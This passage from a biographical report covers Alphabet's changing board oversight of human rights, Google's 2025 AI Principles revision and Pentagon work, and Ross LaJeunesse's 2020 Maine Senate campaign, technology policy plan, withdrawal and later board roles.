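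The Alphabet board's oversight of human rights has since become less explicit. In 2020 the board gave its Audit and Compliance Committee formal responsibility for civil and human rights. In October 2025 it divided that committee's work between two committees, and neither the *Audit Committee* charter nor the *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter mentions human rights. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, said the change left no committee clearly responsible for them. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board's chair, John Hennessy, presented the change as an improvement because the new committee could concentrate on regulatory and operational risks.

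The board still receives some human rights information. According to a policy statement by Google Germany, the Risk and Compliance Committee received the results of a supply-chain risk analysis in late 2025, and a council of senior leaders still oversees the human rights program.

Google weakened its AI Principles in February 2025 by removing a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravened international law and human rights (Tiku and De Vynck, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In the new text, Google promises human oversight and due diligence "to align with user goals, social responsibility" and human rights principles (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *US corporate human rights index Alphabet July 2025*, 2025).

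Google's *Responsible AI* justified the revision by citing rapid changes in AI and global competition over it. Google said democracies should lead AI development and companies should work with governments to support national security. It also said its work would stay consistent with human rights principles and that it would weigh benefits against risks in each case. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is too harsh, since due diligence can stop a harmful project, but Google did replace a ban with a process whose outcome it decides. Solomon had warned of this weakness in company ethics rules five years earlier.

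The revision also removed an obstacle to the kind of military work that had caused the dispute over Maven. Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that Google took on new AI contracts with the Pentagon in 2026 and that one of its directors resigned over them. Alex Turner, who worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had tried and failed to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company.

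## The 2020 Senate campaign and later work

LaJeunesse filed to run for the US Senate on November 6, 2019, about six months after he left Google. He wanted the Democratic nomination to challenge Susan Collins, a Republican who had represented Maine for four terms. He was 49 and had never run for office. He withdrew after 20 weeks, more than two months before the primary's planned date.

He had probably been considering a campaign for some time. According to Maine Public's *Former Google Executive To Join Democratic Primary Race For Susan Collins' Seat* (2019), he registered to vote in Biddeford in May 2019. That month he also registered a website under his own name, apparently for a campaign. This timing makes it harder to separate his refusal to sign Google's nondisclosure agreement from his political plans, because he seems to have been thinking about both at around the same time. But it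 isn't evidence of his motives in 2017, when he first proposed the human rights program.

### A Biddeford candidate

LaJeunesse gave his first campaign speech in Mechanics Park in Biddeford on November 9. He talked more about his family than about Google. His grandparents had come from Quebec to work in the mills, and he grew up on a farm in nearby Arundel. His father drove a truck for UPS, and his mother looked after neighbors' children and cleaned houses. He told News Center Maine that the family kept animals and a large garden because they needed the food.

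LaJeunesse most often told the story of his parents' hardware store. When it failed, assessors from the bank came to the house to decide whether to foreclose. His parents later borrowed money to open another store, on Elm Street in Biddeford, and ran it for 21 years. LaJeunesse told the Sun Journal that he was running largely because many people in Maine were still being left behind. He planned to talk about "two Maines", one consisting of the places visitors saw and some prosperous coastal areas, and the other of the struggling rest of the state.

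His career made this case harder to make to voters. He had spent most of it in California and Washington, and Google had made him wealthy. The Bangor Daily News reported that he had given nearly $143,000 to federal candidates and causes, including $5,600 to Pete Buttigieg, who was then running for president. It also noted that Maine Democrats usually worked their way up through lower offices before entering a race of this size.

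Even in Biddeford, LaJeunesse could not count on the party's support. Ryan Fecteau, the city's state representative and the assistant majority leader of the Maine House, had received contributions from LaJeunesse but endorsed Sara Gideon, the House speaker. Susan Deschambault, a state senator from Biddeford, came to the launch and praised him but had not endorsed anyone.

### Rivals, money and endorsements

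Gideon was the clear favorite. The Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the national party's organization for Senate races, had backed her before LaJeunesse entered. Maine Public reported that this support could make it harder for him to hire staff and raise money. Two other Democrats were running to Gideon's left: Betsy Sweet, a lobbyist and progressive activist, and Bre Kidman, a defense lawyer from Saco.

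LaJeunesse was close to Gideon on most issues. Both preferred a public option, a government health plan that people could choose instead of private insurance, while Sweet and Kidman supported Medicare for All, which would move everyone to government insurance. Gideon had a record in the state legislature and far more money, so LaJeunesse needed to give voters who liked these positions another reason to choose him. Technology policy and his experience at Google were the most distinctive parts of his candidacy.

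Gideon had raised $4.2 million by the end of September 2019, before LaJeunesse joined the race. Collins had raised nearly $8.6 million, more than any politician in Maine's history. LaJeunesse started by buying $50,000 of advertising. In January 2020 the Portland Press Herald reported that he was launching his campaign with $600,000, part of which he had provided himself. The newspaper did not give his share, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people were willing to donate to him.

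At the end of 2019, his campaign had about $376,000 in hand and Gideon's had $2.77 million, according to Roll Call's *Maine Senate candidate has big overhaul plan for Big Tech* (2020). She had more than seven times as much. These figures are bank balances, and the total he raised over the whole campaign is unclear.

His most important endorsement came on January 23, 2020, from the LGBTQ Victory Fund, a national organization that works to elect LGBTQ candidates. He would have been the first openly gay man elected to the Senate. Sweet is bisexual and Kidman is non-binary, so the fund was choosing among three LGBTQ candidates in the same primary. The fund explained in *Victory Fund Endorses Ross LaJeunesse for U.S. Senate in Maine* that it picked him for his résumé, campaign team and fundraising.

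LaJeunesse sat on the board of the fund's sister organization, the Victory Institute, which trains and supports LGBTQ people for public leadership. The fund disclosed this, and its president, Annise Parker, said she knew him well. Its endorsement was useful to him but was not an independent judgment of the three candidates. The endorsement also exaggerated his role at Google by crediting him with the decision to stop censoring search results in China, which he had only carried out.

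LaJeunesse used the endorsement to argue that the race was still open. He told the Associated Press that people in Maine did not necessarily like it when Washington "tries to dictate who our nominee is going to be".

### His plan for technology companies

In his January 2020 essay about leaving Google, LaJeunesse called for more government oversight of companies like it, The Washington Times reported. In February he published a ten-point plan for technology that turned this into proposals for legislation. His emphasis had changed considerably since his time at Google. In 2012 he had told the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that private companies, users and engineers, not governments, had given children access to far more information than he had growing up.

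By 2020 LaJeunesse was saying that "government regulation is the answer". As evidence he cited Project Dragonfly, which he said ended as soon as Google's chief executive had to testify about it. Congressional pressure may well have helped to end the project, but it was not the only pressure, since The Intercept had exposed the project months before the hearing.

On privacy, he wanted people to control how companies used their data and to receive a share of the profits when companies sold it. People could also use internet services without sharing any data, according to Axios' *A former Google executive is vying for Susan Collins' Senate seat* (2020). That option would have been the more radical change, because many free services depend on advertising that uses personal data and might need to charge people who shared none or find another way to make money. Neither Axios nor Roll Call reported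 how he would handle this or calculate each person's share of the profits. He also proposed larger penalties for companies that let hackers obtain users' data.

His proposal on facial recognition was more specific than that. A scan of someone's face would belong to that person rather than to the company that collected it, and the company would need the person's clear, informed, opt-in consent before storing the scan and using it commercially. The consent rule, as Roll Call quoted it, covered commercial uses, so it would not by itself have restricted police use of facial recognition.

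The plan's proposals on whistleblowers were the closest to his own experience. He wanted legal protection for technology workers who disclosed conduct that was "illegal and unethical" or that threatened users' rights, safety or security. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would set up a special unit to review their claims. A project can endanger people without breaking American law, so the reference to users' rights might have protected an employee who revealed something like Dragonfly. But "rights" is broad, and the commission or the courts would have had to decide which disclosures it covered.

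LaJeunesse also wanted to change how the government judged monopolies. Under the consumer welfare standard, authorities ask whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and he argued that they relied too heavily on prices. Google and Facebook gave many of their products away, so a test based on price could miss the harm they did. He wanted authorities to consider a company's dominance, how much data it held and its effect on people's privacy and autonomy. His criticism of relying on price was sound, but in the passages Roll Call quoted, he called for re-evaluating the standard without saying what should replace it.

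LaJeunesse told Axios that expanding high-speed internet was his top priority. He had worked on the subject in California, and when he and his husband moved back to Maine, they had to choose a house with a connection fast enough for his husband to work remotely. The plan also supported net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and called for the federal government to work with technology companies on teaching computer science.

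The plan addressed AI mainly through its effects on jobs and elections. LaJeunesse said the country faced "a tsunami of job disruption" from AI and automation and that Congress was ignoring it. He wanted a national strategy to give displaced workers retraining and temporary financial help. Roll Call's account does not include a budget or eligibility rules.

To draw attention to deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, his campaign produced one of Collins voting to convict President Trump at his impeachment trial. She had voted to acquit him. The video demonstrated the problem and attacked his opponent, but it was risky because a clip can easily circulate without its explanation. He criticized Congress for failing to act on deepfakes, but Axios did not report a specific rule that he wanted Congress to pass.

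At Google, LaJeunesse had objected to the company's AI center in Beijing and to Project Maven, its Pentagon drone contract. These were among his main concerns there, but neither outlet reported that his plan included a proposal on military AI or joint research with China. He wanted technology companies to "uphold and promote human and civil rights", but Roll Call did not report whether he wanted the law to require the human rights assessments he had asked Google to adopt.

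The plan was unusually detailed for a Senate candidate at the time, and Roll Call noted that few candidates had made technology central to their campaigns. It got him national coverage, but there is little sign that it won him many votes in Maine. Mistler reported in *Former Google Exec Ends Bid For Senate Seat* that polling showed the campaign had been slow to gain support, though he gave no figures.

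### Withdrawal

LaJeunesse opened his campaign headquarters in Biddeford on February 20, 2020, shortly before the coronavirus pandemic made ordinary campaigning impossible. In mid-March he isolated himself after a possible exposure to the virus and promised to keep campaigning electronically, according to the Bangor Daily News (2020). He withdrew about a week later, on March 26.

LaJeunesse said in his statement, reprinted in The County's *LaJeunesse ends U.S. Senate campaign*, his team had concluded there was "no longer a path to victory". He had planned to meet voters in person where they lived and worked, but could no longer do so. He also felt unable to ask supporters for money and time during a health and economic crisis.

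The pandemic hurt LaJeunesse more than Gideon because he was much less well known in the state. But he was far behind before it began, with weak polling, while Gideon had the national party's support and several times as much money. The pandemic probably ended a campaign that was already unlikely to succeed.

LaJeunesse endorsed Gideon in the same statement. He said Sweet and Kidman were running for the right reasons, but Gideon was the only Democrat who could beat Collins. The Associated Press reported that he called on the party to unify behind one candidate. Two months earlier he had objected to Washington's influence over the nomination, and Gideon was Washington's choice. However, he had told Axios in February that he would fully support whoever won the nomination, because defeating Collins was most important.

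Gideon won the nomination but lost to Collins in November 2020. Collins still held the seat in 2026, when she faced another Democrat, Troy Jackson, according to PBS News' *How Troy Jackson went from Maine logger to Democratic nominee for Senate*.

### Teaching and board work

By December 2020 LaJeunesse was an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It is unclear what he taught or how long he stayed.

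On December 3 of that year he moderated an online discussion of LGBTQ rights in American foreign policy, held by the Victory Institute and the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank. It was part of the institute's annual conference for LGBTQ leaders. He and his husband, Patrick Oathout, sponsored the session, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *LGBTQ Rights and US Foreign Policy*. Claudia López, the mayor of Bogotá, gave the main address.

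LaJeunesse asked the panel what the State Department should do under the incoming administration. The speakers recommended better training for diplomats and more visible support from American officials abroad. They also agreed that the United States should not see itself as the only leader on the subject and could learn from other countries. The Inter-American Dialogue summary records his question but not his views.

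His speaker biography for the Dialogue also lists him as a board member of the Victory Institute and a trustee of Freedom House, a nonprofit that promotes democracy and human rights worldwide. The biography is undated, but it gives the same Georgetown title as the event listing and links to no other event, so the Dialogue most likely published it for the December discussion. He had been on the Victory Institute's board since at least January 2020, and it is unclear whether he has left.

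He had left Freedom House's board by March 10, 2023, when the organization published a list of its trustees without his name (Freedom House, 2023). Its *Board & Leadership* page did not list him in 2026 either. Little is documented about his work after the 2020 discussion, including any comments on AI.
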